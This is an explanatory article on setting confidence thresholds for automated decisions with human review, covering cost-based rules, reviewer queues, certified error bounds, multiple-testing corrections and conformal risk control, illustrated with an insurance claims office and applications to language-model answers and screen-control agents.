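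The same reading is too optimistic for whole documents. Suppose an invoice has 20 fields that all score 0.975, and errors in different fields are independent. The chance that every field is right is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of such invoices contain an error. Even at 0.995 per field, about 10% do. Errors are rarely independent, since one blurred scan can spoil several fields. With or without independence, the chance of at least one error lies between the largest single-field error probability and the sum of them all, here 2.5% and 50%. To guarantee that it is at most 2.5%, the 20 field scores would need to average at least 0.99875. These figures also assume that the field scores stay calibrated among the documents that pass.

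A safer method is to calibrate one score for the whole document, counting the document as right only if every important field is right. The evaluation framework in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) is built on this principle. It treats a financial fact as a combination of entity, attribute, value, unit, period, sign and place on the page, and counts the fact as wrong if any part is wrong. For example, a bank statement might show a payroll payment as (480,000.00), with the brackets marking money paid out. If the system records +480,000.00, the fact is wrong because the sign is wrong, even though every digit is correct.

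Lonkar also sets a separate error limit for each critical kind of mistake, such as wrong signs or account numbers, because a good average can hide a serious failure. With ten equally weighted measures, a system that is perfect on nine and scores zero on account numbers averages 0.90, which is higher than a system that scores 0.85 on all ten. If no cut-off meets every limit, the organisation should not automate the decision. Lonkar has not tested this theoretical framework on a real system.

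### When a review is worth its cost

Let *q* be the probability that the model's output is right, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer, *R* the cost of a review, and *e* the probability that the reviewer gets the case wrong. Then:

> expected cost of accepting = (1 − *q*) × *L*
>
> expected cost of review = *R* + *e* × *L*

Accepting is at least as cheap when (1 − *q*) × *L* ≤ *R* + *e* × *L*. Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives the rule:

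> accept if *q* ≥ 1 − *R* ÷ *L* − *e*

If a review costs 5 and a wrong payment costs 250, the cut-off with perfect reviewers is 1 − 5 ÷ 250 = 0.98. If reviewers get 1% of cases wrong, the cut-off falls to 0.97, because each review prevents less harm for the same price. Lonkar proves this version of the rule and suggests measuring how often reviewers accept the model's mistakes and how often they change correct outputs. The relevant *e* is the reviewers' error rate on cases near the cut-off, which may be higher than their average.

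With perfect reviewers, this is Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with a review cost that can vary from case to case. The cost of an error can vary too. If reviewers are perfect, a review costs 5 and a wrong payment costs the amount of the claim, the confidence cut-off is 0.75 for a claim of 20 and 0.998 for a claim of 2,500. Claims of 5 or less are never worth reviewing.

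The office can also compare total costs on its 2,000 past claims. The next table uses an assumed cost of 250 per error, whether the office wrongly paid or wrongly refused a claim.

| Confidence threshold *c* | Accepted errors | Reviews | Total cost, perfect reviewers | Total cost, reviewers wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 | 1,400 | 7,750 | 11,250 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 10,500 |
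| 0.90 | 26 | 700 | 10,000 | 11,750 |
| 0.80 | 64 | 400 | 18,000 | 19,000 |

The cheapest of the four candidate thresholds is 0.99 if reviewers are perfect and 0.95 if they make mistakes. Claims scoring between these two thresholds have a 2.3% error rate, so reviewing them saves money if the break-even rate is 2%, but not if it is 3%. The 0.90 threshold meets the office's 2% error target but is not the cheapest in either column, because the target limits the average error while the cost rule applies to each additional claim.

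Small calibration errors matter with a cut-off this high. If claims scoring 0.98 are right only 97% of the time, accepting one costs 7.50 on average, while a perfect review costs 5. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed separate cut-offs for different categories. In Khan and Misri's test, poor calibration cancelled the benefit of automation. They set the cost of an error at 1 and of a review at 0.1, so reviewing everything would cost 0.100 per question. The best single cut-off on the original scores cost 0.103, and recalibration reduced this to 0.090.

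### Two cut-offs for yes/no decisions

The two possible mistakes in a yes/no decision often have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is valid. Paying automatically risks a wrong payment, and refusing automatically risks a wrong refusal. With perfect reviewers, the cost rule applied to each side gives:

> pay if *p* ≥ 1 − *R* ÷ (cost of a wrong payment)
>
> refuse if *p* ≤ *R* ÷ (cost of a wrong refusal)

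If a wrong payment costs 250 and a wrong refusal 500, the office pays at a probability of 0.98 or above, refuses at 0.01 or below, and reviews everything in between. When both mistakes cost the same, the cut-offs are symmetrical. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the exact probability doesn't matter as long as it falls on the correct side of each cut-off. If the upper cut-off is 0.80, then 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A model could therefore learn the two boundaries directly, without estimating probabilities.

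### Limited reviewers and long queues

The cost rule assumes that the office can buy any number of reviews at the same price. If it has time for only 700 reviews per 2,000 claims, its cut-off is 0.90, even if the rule gives a higher one. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that minimise the cost of errors while keeping the share of reviewed cases below a fixed limit. If the office could add capacity, each extra perfect review of an accepted claim scoring between 0.90 and 0.95 would cost 5 and prevent an expected loss of 11.67, since these claims have a 4.7% error rate.

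When claims differ in size, the office should rank them by expected loss instead of confidence. A claim of 2,500 with 0.99 confidence has an expected loss of 25, while a claim of 50 with 0.80 confidence has an expected loss of 10, so the office should review the larger claim first even though its confidence is higher. If some reviews take longer than others, Lonkar's framework limits total reviewer hours instead of the number of reviews.

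*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* applies two cut-offs and a fixed review budget to matching database records. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the probabilities are calibrated and reviewers are perfect, a review prevents an error with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. The best cases to review are therefore those closest to 0.5. This changes if the aim is to maximise F1, which ignores correctly rejected pairs:

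> F1 = 2 × true matches accepted ÷ (2 × true matches accepted + false matches accepted + true matches missed)

The paper used three invented distributions of scores and tested each of 900 pairs of cut-offs in 100 simulations of 10,000 cases. With half the scores clustered near 0 and half near 1, the best F1 was about 0.93 when reviewers saw 20% of the cases. Beyond a certain point, further reviews added little. On scores from a real matching system, the same calculation gave an F1 above 0.985 when reviewers saw fewer than 3% of the pairs the system had scored.

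The real-system figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knew which of those pairs truly matched. The calculation estimated the errors from the scores, assuming perfect calibration and perfect reviewers, so overconfident scores would make the result look better. The paper's formal objective is also odd because it counts only the true matches found, whether the system or a reviewer accepts them. The upper cut-off therefore has no effect on it, although the F1 results depend on both cut-offs.

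A fixed budget ignores delay, but each review also holds up the cases behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this with a standard formula from queueing theory. For one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average wait before work on a case begins is:

> wait = λ × *v* ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × *m*))

λ is the number of cases arriving per hour, *m* the average time per case in hours, and *v* the average of the squared time. If every review takes six minutes, the average wait is 12 minutes when eight cases arrive per hour and 57 minutes when 9.5 do. A slightly stricter confidence threshold can therefore cause long delays if reviewers are already busy.

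Accepting more cases doesn't necessarily shorten the queue, because errors that get through may return as corrections or complaints. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI assistance cuts the average staff time per case from 60 to 51 minutes, but 15% of cases come back for long corrections. As a result, it shortens waits compared with fully manual work only when more than about 0.76 cases arrive per hour, close to the manual system's limit of one.

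They also derive when a reviewer should check an AI output at all. Let θ be the cost of an hour of reviewer time, including the delay to other cases, *K* the cost of an error that gets through, and κ the rate at which checking removes the remaining risk of error. The first moments of checking are worthwhile only if:

> probability of error > θ ÷ (κ × *K*)

The error probability below which nobody checks an output, θ, rises as the queue grows, so riskier outputs go unchecked. In a worked example with invented figures, high-risk outputs become more common while the number of cases stays the same. The average wait more than doubles, and θ rises from 0.106 to 0.329. The confidence cut-off for acceptance therefore falls from 0.89 to 0.67 as the work becomes riskier. The model assumes that the organisation can put a price on errors and will accept more of them to save time. A fixed limit on the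 error rate among accepted outputs would prevent that trade-off, and the office would have to hire more reviewers or let customers wait.

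## Confidence thresholds with a guaranteed error limit

Of the office's four cut-offs, 0.90 is the loosest that met the 2% target on past claims, with 26 errors among 1,300 accepted claims (65% coverage). Choosing it for that reason is risky, because a past error rate depends on both luck and the true error rate, which is the rate over an unlimited number of claims of the same kind.

### Why the loosest passing cut-off overshoots

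If the true error rate at a threshold of 0.90 were 2.5%, a calibration set of this size would still contain 26 or fewer errors about 14% of the time, and the office would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Trying several cut-offs makes this more likely. Suppose two cut-offs both have true error rates just above 2%, and the looser one accepts twice as many claims. Each has about a 50% chance of showing a past rate of 2% or less, and there is about a 62% chance that at least one does. The office's choice then depends partly on luck as well as on how good the cut-off is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes correcting for it as an active area of research.

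A larger calibration set makes the overshoot smaller but not less frequent. At the cut-off where the true error rate is exactly 2%, the error rate on past cases is 2% or less in about half of all calibration sets, whatever their size. When that happens, the office picks that cut-off or a looser one. If looser cut-offs have higher true error rates and the office tries closely spaced ones, it will exceed its target about half the time or more.

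### An upper bound for one cut-off

The remedy is to compare the target with an upper bound on the true error rate instead of the past rate. Let *n* be the number of accepted calibration cases, *k* the number of errors among them, and δ the risk of a wrong bound that the office will tolerate. A δ of 0.05 corresponds to a confidence level of 95%, which describes the reliability of the method and has nothing to do with the model's confidence scores. The Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934, is the value of *b* that solves:

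> sum over *j* = 0, …, *k* of C(*n*, *j*) × *b*^*j* × (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = δ

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate is *b*. For 26 errors in 1,300 claims, *b* is 2.8%, so a true error rate of 2.8% would produce 26 errors or fewer only 5% of the time. The spreadsheet function BETA.INV(1 − δ, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*) also gives *b*.

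The bound falls below the true error rate only when the calibration set has so few errors that the probability of seeing that many or fewer is at most δ, here 5%. The bound is therefore at or above the true rate in at least 95% of calibration sets, whatever the model, score or sample size. A threshold is certified if its bound is at or below the target.

The calculation assumes that claims are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The formula counts forty claims from the same burst water main as forty pieces of evidence about the model, but they may provide little more than one claim would. The limit applies to the long-run error rate, not to every batch. With a true error rate of 1.9%, the next 1,000 accepted claims would contain more than 20 errors about 35% of the time.

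If there are no errors at all, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)^*n* = δ. Certifying a target *r* then takes at least log δ ÷ log(1 − *r*) accepted cases, which is roughly 3 ÷ *r* at 95%. Each error raises the number:

| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed to certify 2% | Accepted cases needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 236 | 473 |
| 3 | 386 | 773 |

These are accepted cases, so an office that accepts half its claims needs about 300 calibration claims to have any chance of certifying a 2% error limit. The closer the past error rate is to the limit, the more accepted cases the office needs. It needs about 600 if the past rate is 1% and about 2,250 if it is 1.5%, and no number is enough if the past rate is exactly 2%.

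### Correcting for several cut-offs

The bound is valid for one cut-off the office chose before looking at the errors. *CascadeFilter* (2026), a paper on filtering records by meaning, explains that a separate bound for each candidate cut-off is not enough when the calibration results determine which one is chosen. In the example with two cut-offs whose true error rates are just above the target, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is about 8%.

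The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of cut-offs. With four candidates, the office computes each bound with δ = 0.0125, a confidence level of 98.75%. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Four bounds that are each wrong at most 1.25% of the time are therefore all correct at least 95% of the time. The office may then choose any cut-off whose bound meets the target, for any reason. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) applies the same reasoning to privacy audits and requires the auditor to fix the list of cut-offs independently of the data.

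| Confidence threshold *c* | Errors among accepted claims | Past error rate | Bound at 95% | Bound at 98.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 of 600 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.90 | 26 of 1,300 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 0.80 | 64 of 1,600 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

With Bonferroni, the office can certify only 0.99. It would accept 30% of claims and review twice as many as at 0.90.

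The number of cases needed under the correction grows slowly with the number of cut-offs. Certifying a 2% error limit takes 149 accepted cases with no errors for one cut-off, 217 for four and 377 for a hundred. In *SafeRestore* (2026), a study of restoring industrial images, removing a two-way Bonferroni split lowered the largest bound by only about one percentage point, and runs that had missed the target by 1.2 to 1.8 points still failed. The correction matters more to the claims office because the office's bound at 0.95 is so close to the target.

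Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the cut-offs share most of their accepted cases, because their bounds then tend to be wrong together. This is why the chance in the two-cut-off example was 8% rather than 10%. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) suggests simulating how the error rates at neighbouring cut-offs vary together, which can give much tighter bounds. Unlike Bonferroni with exact bounds, the simulation is an approximation that relies on large samples.

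### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The office sets the order in advance, normally from strictest to loosest, and tests each cut-off at the full 95% level. It stops at the first failure and uses the last cut-off that passed. The bound is 1.3% at 0.99 and 1.9% at 0.95, so both pass. At 0.90 it is 2.8%, so the office stops. It has certified 0.95 and can accept 50% of claims.

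No correction is necessary because the office stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe cut-off, meaning one whose true error rate exceeds the target, only if the earliest unsafe cut-off in the order passes. The office does not know which cut-off that is, but the choice does not depend on the data, so the probability that it passes is at most 5%. The argument works for any order fixed in advance, and *CascadeFilter* notes that it does not require looser cut-offs to have higher error rates. A bad order only reduces coverage. For example, if the office started at 0.80, it would stop immediately and certify nothing.

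The 0.95 threshold only just passes. One more error among the 1,000 claims would raise the bound to 2.06%, and the office would have to use 0.99 instead. It also has to choose between Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing before seeing the results, because running both and keeping the looser threshold is another way to favor thresholds that passed by luck.

A strict first cut-off can end the sequence too early. Suppose the office had started at 0.999, where it accepted 100 claims with no errors. The bound on the error rate would be 3.0%, which is above the limit, so the office would stop there and certify nothing, even though 0.99 and 0.95 would both have passed. One solution is to choose several starting points in advance and divide δ among them, so that a failure ends only the sequence from that start. *CascadeFilter* does something similar for pairs of cut-offs, running a separate sequence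 for each value of one cut-off. Adding more values of the other cut-off then doesn't require dividing δ further.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

In 2017, before these methods were common in machine learning, Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk. It considers every score in the calibration set as a possible cut-off but tests only a few of them:

1. Sort the *m* calibration cases by confidence score.
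2. Use the middle case's score as the cut-off, and compute the Clopper-Pearson bound for the accepted cases with δ divided by log₂ *m*, rounded up.
3. If the bound is below the target, move halfway towards the loosest remaining cut-off. Otherwise, move halfway towards the strictest.
4. Repeat until the number of tests reaches log₂ *m*, rounded up, and return the last cut-off with its bound.

For the office's 2,000 claims, this means 11 tests, each with δ = 0.05 ÷ 11. The published algorithm returns the last cut-off it tried, even if that cut-off missed the target, so a program should instead return the last one that passed.

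Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that classified 93.5% of images correctly. They used about 5,000 images for calibration and another 5,000 for testing, and set δ to 0.001.

| Target error rate | Calibration error rate | Test error rate | Test coverage | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 78.6% | 0.99% |
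| 2% | 1.60% | 1.49% | 84.7% | 1.99% |
| 3% | 2.60% | 2.61% | 89.7% | 2.98% |
| 4% | 3.62% | 3.80% | 93.2% | 3.99% |
| 5% | 4.54% | 4.86% | 96.0% | 4.91% |
| 6% | 5.26% | 5.72% | 97.8% | 6.00% |

The test error rate stayed below the reported bound in every row, but the bounds are too low for the stated 99.9% confidence. The 1% row corresponds to about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images. For those counts, the paper's own formula gives a bound of about 1.3% without correction for multiple tests and 1.5% with it. The bounds in the other five rows are also too low. The formula also gives a higher bound, 2.2% or 2.3%, for the paper's best-known result, a 2% error limit on ImageNet with almost 60% coverage. The paper does not explain these differences.

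The proof also has a gap. It adds up the chances of a wrong bound at each step, calculating each chance as if the cut-off had been fixed in advance. This is correct only for the starting cut-off, because every later one depends on which earlier ones passed, and therefore on which calibration outputs were wrong. For example, after a pass, the search moves to a looser cut-off that accepts all the same cases, and those cases have just shown unusually few errors. The new error count is therefore more likely to be low than the formula assumes.

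A valid union bound must cover every cut-off that the search could have tested, which for the office could be almost any of the 2,000 scores. At 0.99, the bound is 1.8% with the published correction for 11 tests, but 2.9% with a correction for all 2,000, which is above the target.

The published correction is still enough to protect the target in one common situation, where the office fixes its list of cut-offs in advance and the true error rate never falls as the cut-off gets looser. If the search wrongly fails a safe cut-off, it moves to stricter ones, which are also safe. It can therefore certify an unsafe cut-off only if it has correctly judged every cut-off it tested before that. If every judgement were correct, the search would follow a path that does not depend on the calibration data and contains no more cut-offs than the correction allows for. The original algorithm does not quite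 meet these conditions, because it takes its cut-offs from the calibration scores, and a poor confidence score can make the error rate rise at strict cut-offs.

The proof appears to have no published correction, and recent work still uses the result. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same search and the same division of δ to decide when to trust a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates the guarantee as a theorem.

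*Certified by Abstention* (2026), a paper on programs that check language models' reasoning, shows how to take cut-offs from the calibration scores without this gap. Before seeing the data, the user chooses which positions in the sorted list may supply the cut-off, such as the 200th, 400th and 600th highest scores, and divides δ by the number of positions chosen. For the 200th position, the method computes the bound from the 199 cases above it. Given the score at that position, those 199 cases are independent draws from all cases with higher scores, so the formula applies. The proof requires that there be no tied scores. Counting the 200th case too requires another condition, for example that a case exactly at the cut-off is at least as likely to be wrong as the average case above it.

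### Learn then Test

The general framework for these methods comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*. They treat the choice of a cut-off as a series of hypothesis tests. For each cut-off, the hypothesis to disprove is that its true error rate exceeds the target *r*. The evidence against it is a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly *r*:

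> *p* = probability of *k* errors or fewer in *n* cases when each is wrong with probability *r*

For the office's 2% target, the p-values are 0.002 at a threshold of 0.99, 0.038 at 0.95 and 0.55 at 0.90. A p-value is at most δ exactly when the Clopper-Pearson bound is at or below the target, so the p-values and the bounds lead to the same decisions. Fixed-sequence testing compares each p-value with 0.05 and passes the thresholds 0.99 and 0.95, while Bonferroni compares each with 0.0125 and passes only 0.99.

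The family-wise error rate is the probability that a procedure certifies at least one unsafe cut-off. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that if the p-values are valid and the procedure keeps this rate at or below δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every certified cut-off meets the target. Because this guarantee holds for all certified cut-offs at once, the office can use the same calibration data to pick the one with the highest coverage.

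The theorem allows any procedure that controls the family-wise error rate. Fixed-sequence testing can use nearly all of the permitted 5%, while Bonferroni typically produces a much lower error rate and so loses coverage. Sequential graphical testing is more flexible. It gives each cut-off a share of δ and transfers that share to the remaining cut-offs when the cut-off is certified. Suppose the office assigns 0.03 to the 0.99 cut-off and 0.02 to the 0.95 cut-off. Once it certifies 0.99, it can test 0.95 at the full 0.05, and 0.95 passes because its p-value is 0.038. If 0.99 had failed, the office could still have tested 0.95 at 0.02, whereas fixed-sequence testing would have stopped.

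Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the framework to an ImageNet classifier, with an error limit of 15% and δ = 0.1. They used 5,000 images for calibration and tried 1,001 cut-offs between 0 and 1, leaving out any that accepted fewer than 25 images. They also tried a bound that holds for all possible cut-offs at once, but it performed poorly because it solves a harder problem than the user needs.

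The same framework can handle two thresholds together. *BalanceRAG* (2026) uses it to certify pairs of thresholds for a question-answering system that looks up documents. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) limits the error rate on average over calibration sets, rather than in 95% of them.

### Language-model answers

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used both corrections to decide which of a language model's factual answers to accept. They asked GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. With no special instructions, 53% of its answers were wrong. They compared three prompts that asked for a confidence score. The first announced points for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones. The second also offered points for saying "I don't know". The third, the full I-CALM prompt, added principles such as telling the truth and not making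 assumptions without evidence. If the model declined to answer, the researchers made it guess, so that every question had an answer and a score.

They used 20% of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing, with δ = 0.05 and 101 evenly spaced cut-offs fixed in advance. They warn that ordinary confidence intervals around an error curve do not give a valid guarantee once someone has used the curve to choose a cut-off. The table shows the share of test questions accepted, with the error rate among accepted questions in brackets.

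| Prompt | Error limit | Bonferroni | Fixed sequences from ten starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for right and wrong answers | 20% | 20% (13%) | 23% (15%) |
| Points for right and wrong answers | 30% | 43% (24%) | 44% (25%) |
| Also points for "I don't know" | 20% | 25% (17%) | 27% (18%) |
| Also points for "I don't know" | 30% | 44% (25%) | 45% (26%) |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 20% | 16% (14%) | None certified |
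| Full I-CALM prompt | 30% | 43% (24%) | 43% (25%) |

Neither method could certify a 10% limit for any prompt. Fixed sequences usually accepted slightly more answers than Bonferroni, but with the full I-CALM prompt they certified nothing at 20%, while Bonferroni certified a confidence cut-off of 0.94. The likely reason is that 0.94 lay between two of the sequences' starting points. The sequence from the strictest end would have stopped before reaching it because too few answers met the strictest cut-offs, and the next starting point was too loose.

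The full prompt also had the fewest answers accepted at each limit, even though it was the best of the three at making the model decline questions it would get wrong. The cut-off uses only the model's scores, so it ignores whether the model declined. The test error rates were all below their limits, but they come from one random split, so they cannot show whether the guarantee holds in 95% of calibration sets.

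### Screen-control agents

*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) applies a certified threshold to models that operate a computer by choosing where to click on the screen. The method samples ten answers from the model for the same instruction and groups the clicks into regions. It computes an uncertainty score from how widely the clicks spread and how close the two leading regions are. The system accepts a click if its uncertainty is low enough, and otherwise passes the instruction to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro.

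They tested it on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 screenshots with instructions, using 20% of the set for calibration. Holo1.5-7B, a small model, was right 52.41% of the time on its own, and Gemini was right 53.28% of the time. With an error limit of 34% on the small model's accepted clicks, the combined system was right 58.66% of the time. The two models evidently failed on different instructions, so sending the uncertain ones to Gemini helped even though Gemini was barely better overall. Another small model, GTA1-7B, could not meet any tested limit below 46%.

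The accuracy gain was measured directly, but the claimed guarantee has a flaw. Wang and colleagues say they follow Learn then Test, but their algorithm tries every uncertainty score in the calibration set as a cut-off, tests each at the full 95% level, and keeps the loosest one that passes. It doesn't divide δ among the tests or stop at the first failure, and their proof covers only a single fixed cut-off. With about 316 calibration cases, the algorithm can run up to 316 overlapping tests, each of which could pass a bad cut-off by chance, so the true probability of exceeding the limit may be well above 5%.

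Their experiments do not show whether the guarantee holds. The average error rate among accepted clicks over 100 random splits stayed below the limit, but the guarantee concerns how many splits exceed it. If 15 splits went over the limit and the rest stayed well under, the average could still be below it. Counting the splits that exceeded the limit would test the guarantee directly. Fixing a short list of cut-offs in advance would repair the method. Even a valid guarantee at 34% would allow about a third of accepted clicks to be wrong, which is far too many if those clicks can approve payments by mistake, a risk that Wang and colleagues give as a reason for the work.

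## Guarantees on average, and what no guarantee covers

A certified threshold keeps the true error rate within the target for at least 95% of calibration sets, but it does not limit how high the rate can be for the other 5%. A second kind of guarantee limits the average error rate over all the calibration sets the office might have drawn.

A guarantee on the average error rate does not imply a guarantee that holds for 95% of calibration sets, nor the reverse. Suppose the target is 2%, and half of all calibration sets lead to a true error rate of 1% and half to 3%. The average meets the target, but half of the offices using the method exceed it. If 95% of sets lead to 2% and the rest to 50%, the 95% guarantee holds, but the average is 4.4%. Guarantees on average usually allow looser cut-offs, because they need no margin for an unlucky calibration set.

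### Linear expectation constraints

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, turn the choice of a cut-off into a simple sum. Let α be the target. Each accepted calibration case adds 1 − α if the output was wrong and −α if it was right, and reviewed cases add nothing. The total is the number of errors minus α times the number of accepted cases. For a fixed cut-off, the accepted-set error rate is at most α exactly when the long-run average of this quantity is zero or less. This is the linear expectation constraint that gives the method its name. For a finite calibration set, the total must be −1 or less:

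> errors + 1 ≤ α × accepted cases

The extra 1 allows for the new case, which might be an error. The office then picks the loosest cut-off that passes.

| Confidence threshold *c* | Errors + 1 | 2% of accepted claims | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 13 | 20 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 27 | 26 | No |
| 0.80 | 65 | 32 | No |

LEC chooses 0.95, the same cut-off that fixed-sequence testing certified. At 0.90 there were 26 errors. LEC would have allowed 25, while certification would have required 17 or fewer. With a finer list of cut-offs, the two methods could choose differently. If 0.91 accepted 1,250 claims with 23 errors, LEC would choose it and accept 62.5% of claims. The office could not certify that cut-off, because the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 2.6%.

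Wang and colleagues found a similar difference on TriviaQA, averaging over 500 random splits of the data. With a 5% target and the language model Qwen2.5-14B, LEC accepted 71.9% of the correct answers, while a method based on Clopper-Pearson bounds accepted 62.4%. On multiple-choice questions, another model's error rate averaged 4.97%, against the 5% target. The average is the right test for this kind of guarantee, but an average so close to the target suggests that many individual splits exceeded it.

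They also tested a chain of two models, in which the second handles the questions that the first is unsure about. When they set each model's cut-off separately, the whole system exceeded the limit, probably because the second model's cut-off was based on all questions, while in use that model received only the ones left over from the first. Setting the two cut-offs together kept the system within the limit, but it sometimes accepted only slightly more questions than a single model. At a 5% target, the system accepted 33.9% of the questions, compared with 20.3% for the first model alone and 33.4% for the second alone.

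### A gap in the theorem

The guarantee in the LEC theorem cannot hold for every score. According to the theorem, if past and new cases are exchangeable, an accepted new case is wrong with probability at most α, averaged over calibration sets. Suppose the model is wrong on 4% of claims and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. In at least 13% of calibration sets, the 50 most confident outputs are all right, which is enough for LEC to accept some claims at a 2% target. Each claim it then accepts has a 4% chance of being wrong. Any rule that sometimes accepts claims would fail in the same way with this score.

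The proof reuses an argument that works when loosening the cut-off can only increase the loss, but in LEC, accepting one more claim can move the sum in either direction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* studies nearly the same rule and adds a correction for how much the chosen cut-off changes when one case is left out. In a test with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, the estimated correction was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test was much more conservative.

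That correction applies to errors counted over all cases, so it must be divided by coverage to give the excess error rate among accepted cases. The paper's formula omits this step. If the office accepted half its claims, 0.006 would become 1.2 percentage points, more than half of its 2% target. The paper also estimates the correction by resampling the calibration data, but doesn't prove that the estimate is reliable.

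Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, give a worst-case correction that needs no such estimate. For *m* cut-offs fixed in advance, *n* independent calibration cases and losses between 0 and 1, the average loss exceeds the target by at most:

> √(log(2*m*) ÷ (2*n*)) + 1 ÷ (2 × √(2*n* × log(2*m*)))

For the office's four cut-offs and 2,000 claims, this is 2.8 percentage points, which is more than the target. Reducing it to half a point would take about 64,000 claims. Aldirawi and colleagues note that the formula is too cautious when losses vary little, as they do when errors are rare. LEC is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for a score that ranks well, but an office that must prove it meets a limit should use a certified threshold.

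### Conformal selective prediction

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, avoid the problem by guaranteeing two slightly different quantities. The first, marginal deployment risk, is the average loss per incoming case, with reviewed cases counting as zero. If an error counts as 1, this is the chance that a new claim is both accepted and wrong, which equals coverage times the accepted-set error rate. The rule is to accept a new case if:

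> (1 + total loss of calibration cases at least as confident) ÷ (calibration cases + 1) ≤ α

Loosening the cut-off can only add losses, so the borrowed argument works here and exchangeability is enough. With a 2% limit, the office could use a cut-off of 0.90, because 27 ÷ 2,001 is 1.3%, but not 0.80, which gives 3.2%. This limit is easier to meet than one on the error rate among accepted claims. If the office accepts only a tenth of its claims, up to 20% of those accepted can be wrong. Bai and Jin recommend this kind of limit for capping total expected harm, for example at 20 expected wrong automatic decisions per 1,000 incoming claims.

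Losses can take any value from 0 to 1, so a small overpayment can count for less than a large one. Suppose the largest claim is 2,500 and the office divides the cost of each error by that amount. If the 12 errors at 0.95 cost 3,000 in total, their losses add up to 1.2. The rule gives (1.2 + 1) ÷ 2,001, or about 0.0011, which is about 2.75 per incoming claim. The cut-off meets any limit at or above that amount. Almost half of the 2.75 comes from the added 1, which allows for the new claim having the largest possible loss.

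The second quantity, selective deployment risk, is closer to the accepted-set error rate. For a batch of new cases, it is the average of:

> total loss of accepted cases ÷ number of accepted cases

A batch with no accepted cases counts as having an error rate of zero. This makes a guarantee possible even for a useless score, because the many empty batches offset the few in which the rule accepts too much. The error rate in batches with accepted cases can therefore be above the limit.

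Bai and Jin control this quantity by giving each new case an e-value, a non-negative number that is higher when the calibration data suggest a smaller loss. The product of a case's e-value and its loss must average at most 1. In a batch of *m* cases, the method finds the largest *k* for which at least *k* cases have an e-value of *m* ÷ (α × *k*) or more, and accepts those cases. The loss of each accepted case is then at most α × *k* ÷ *m* times the product of its loss and e-value. Adding up these bounds and dividing by *k* gives an average loss of at most α.

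The decision on one claim therefore depends on the others in its batch. With 100 claims and a 2% limit, accepting 50 requires each to have an e-value of at least 100, while accepting only one requires an e-value of at least 5,000. The same claim could be accepted in one batch but sent to review in another. The office also has to wait for the whole batch before deciding any claim, and may find the result hard to explain to a customer.

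### Selective auto-labelling

Selective auto-labelling applies this kind of guarantee to a large unlabelled dataset. A model labels every item, the method keeps the labels most likely to be right, and people or stronger models label the rest. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* limits the false labelling rate, which is the selective deployment risk when every error counts as 1.

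The method ranks each new output's confidence among the calibration outputs that the model got wrong. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way of limiting the share of false findings among many tests, with a correction for the model's overall accuracy. Apart from random tie-breaking, it accepts all new cases above a cut-off if:

> (calibration errors above the cut-off + 1) ÷ (calibration cases + 1) ≤ α × share of new cases above the cut-off

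This is almost the LEC condition, but it counts accepted cases in the new batch instead of the calibration set. At 0.90, the left side is 1.35% for the office, so the cut-off passes if at least 67.5% of the new claims score 0.90 or more. In the calibration set, 65% did. If the scores are higher because the model has become overconfident on a new kind of claim, this rule loosens the cut-off when it shouldn't. The theorem excludes this by assuming all cases are independent draws from one distribution. That assumption is natural for auto-labelling, because people can label a random sample of the collection for calibration, but a claims office has to calibrate on old claims and apply the result to later ones.

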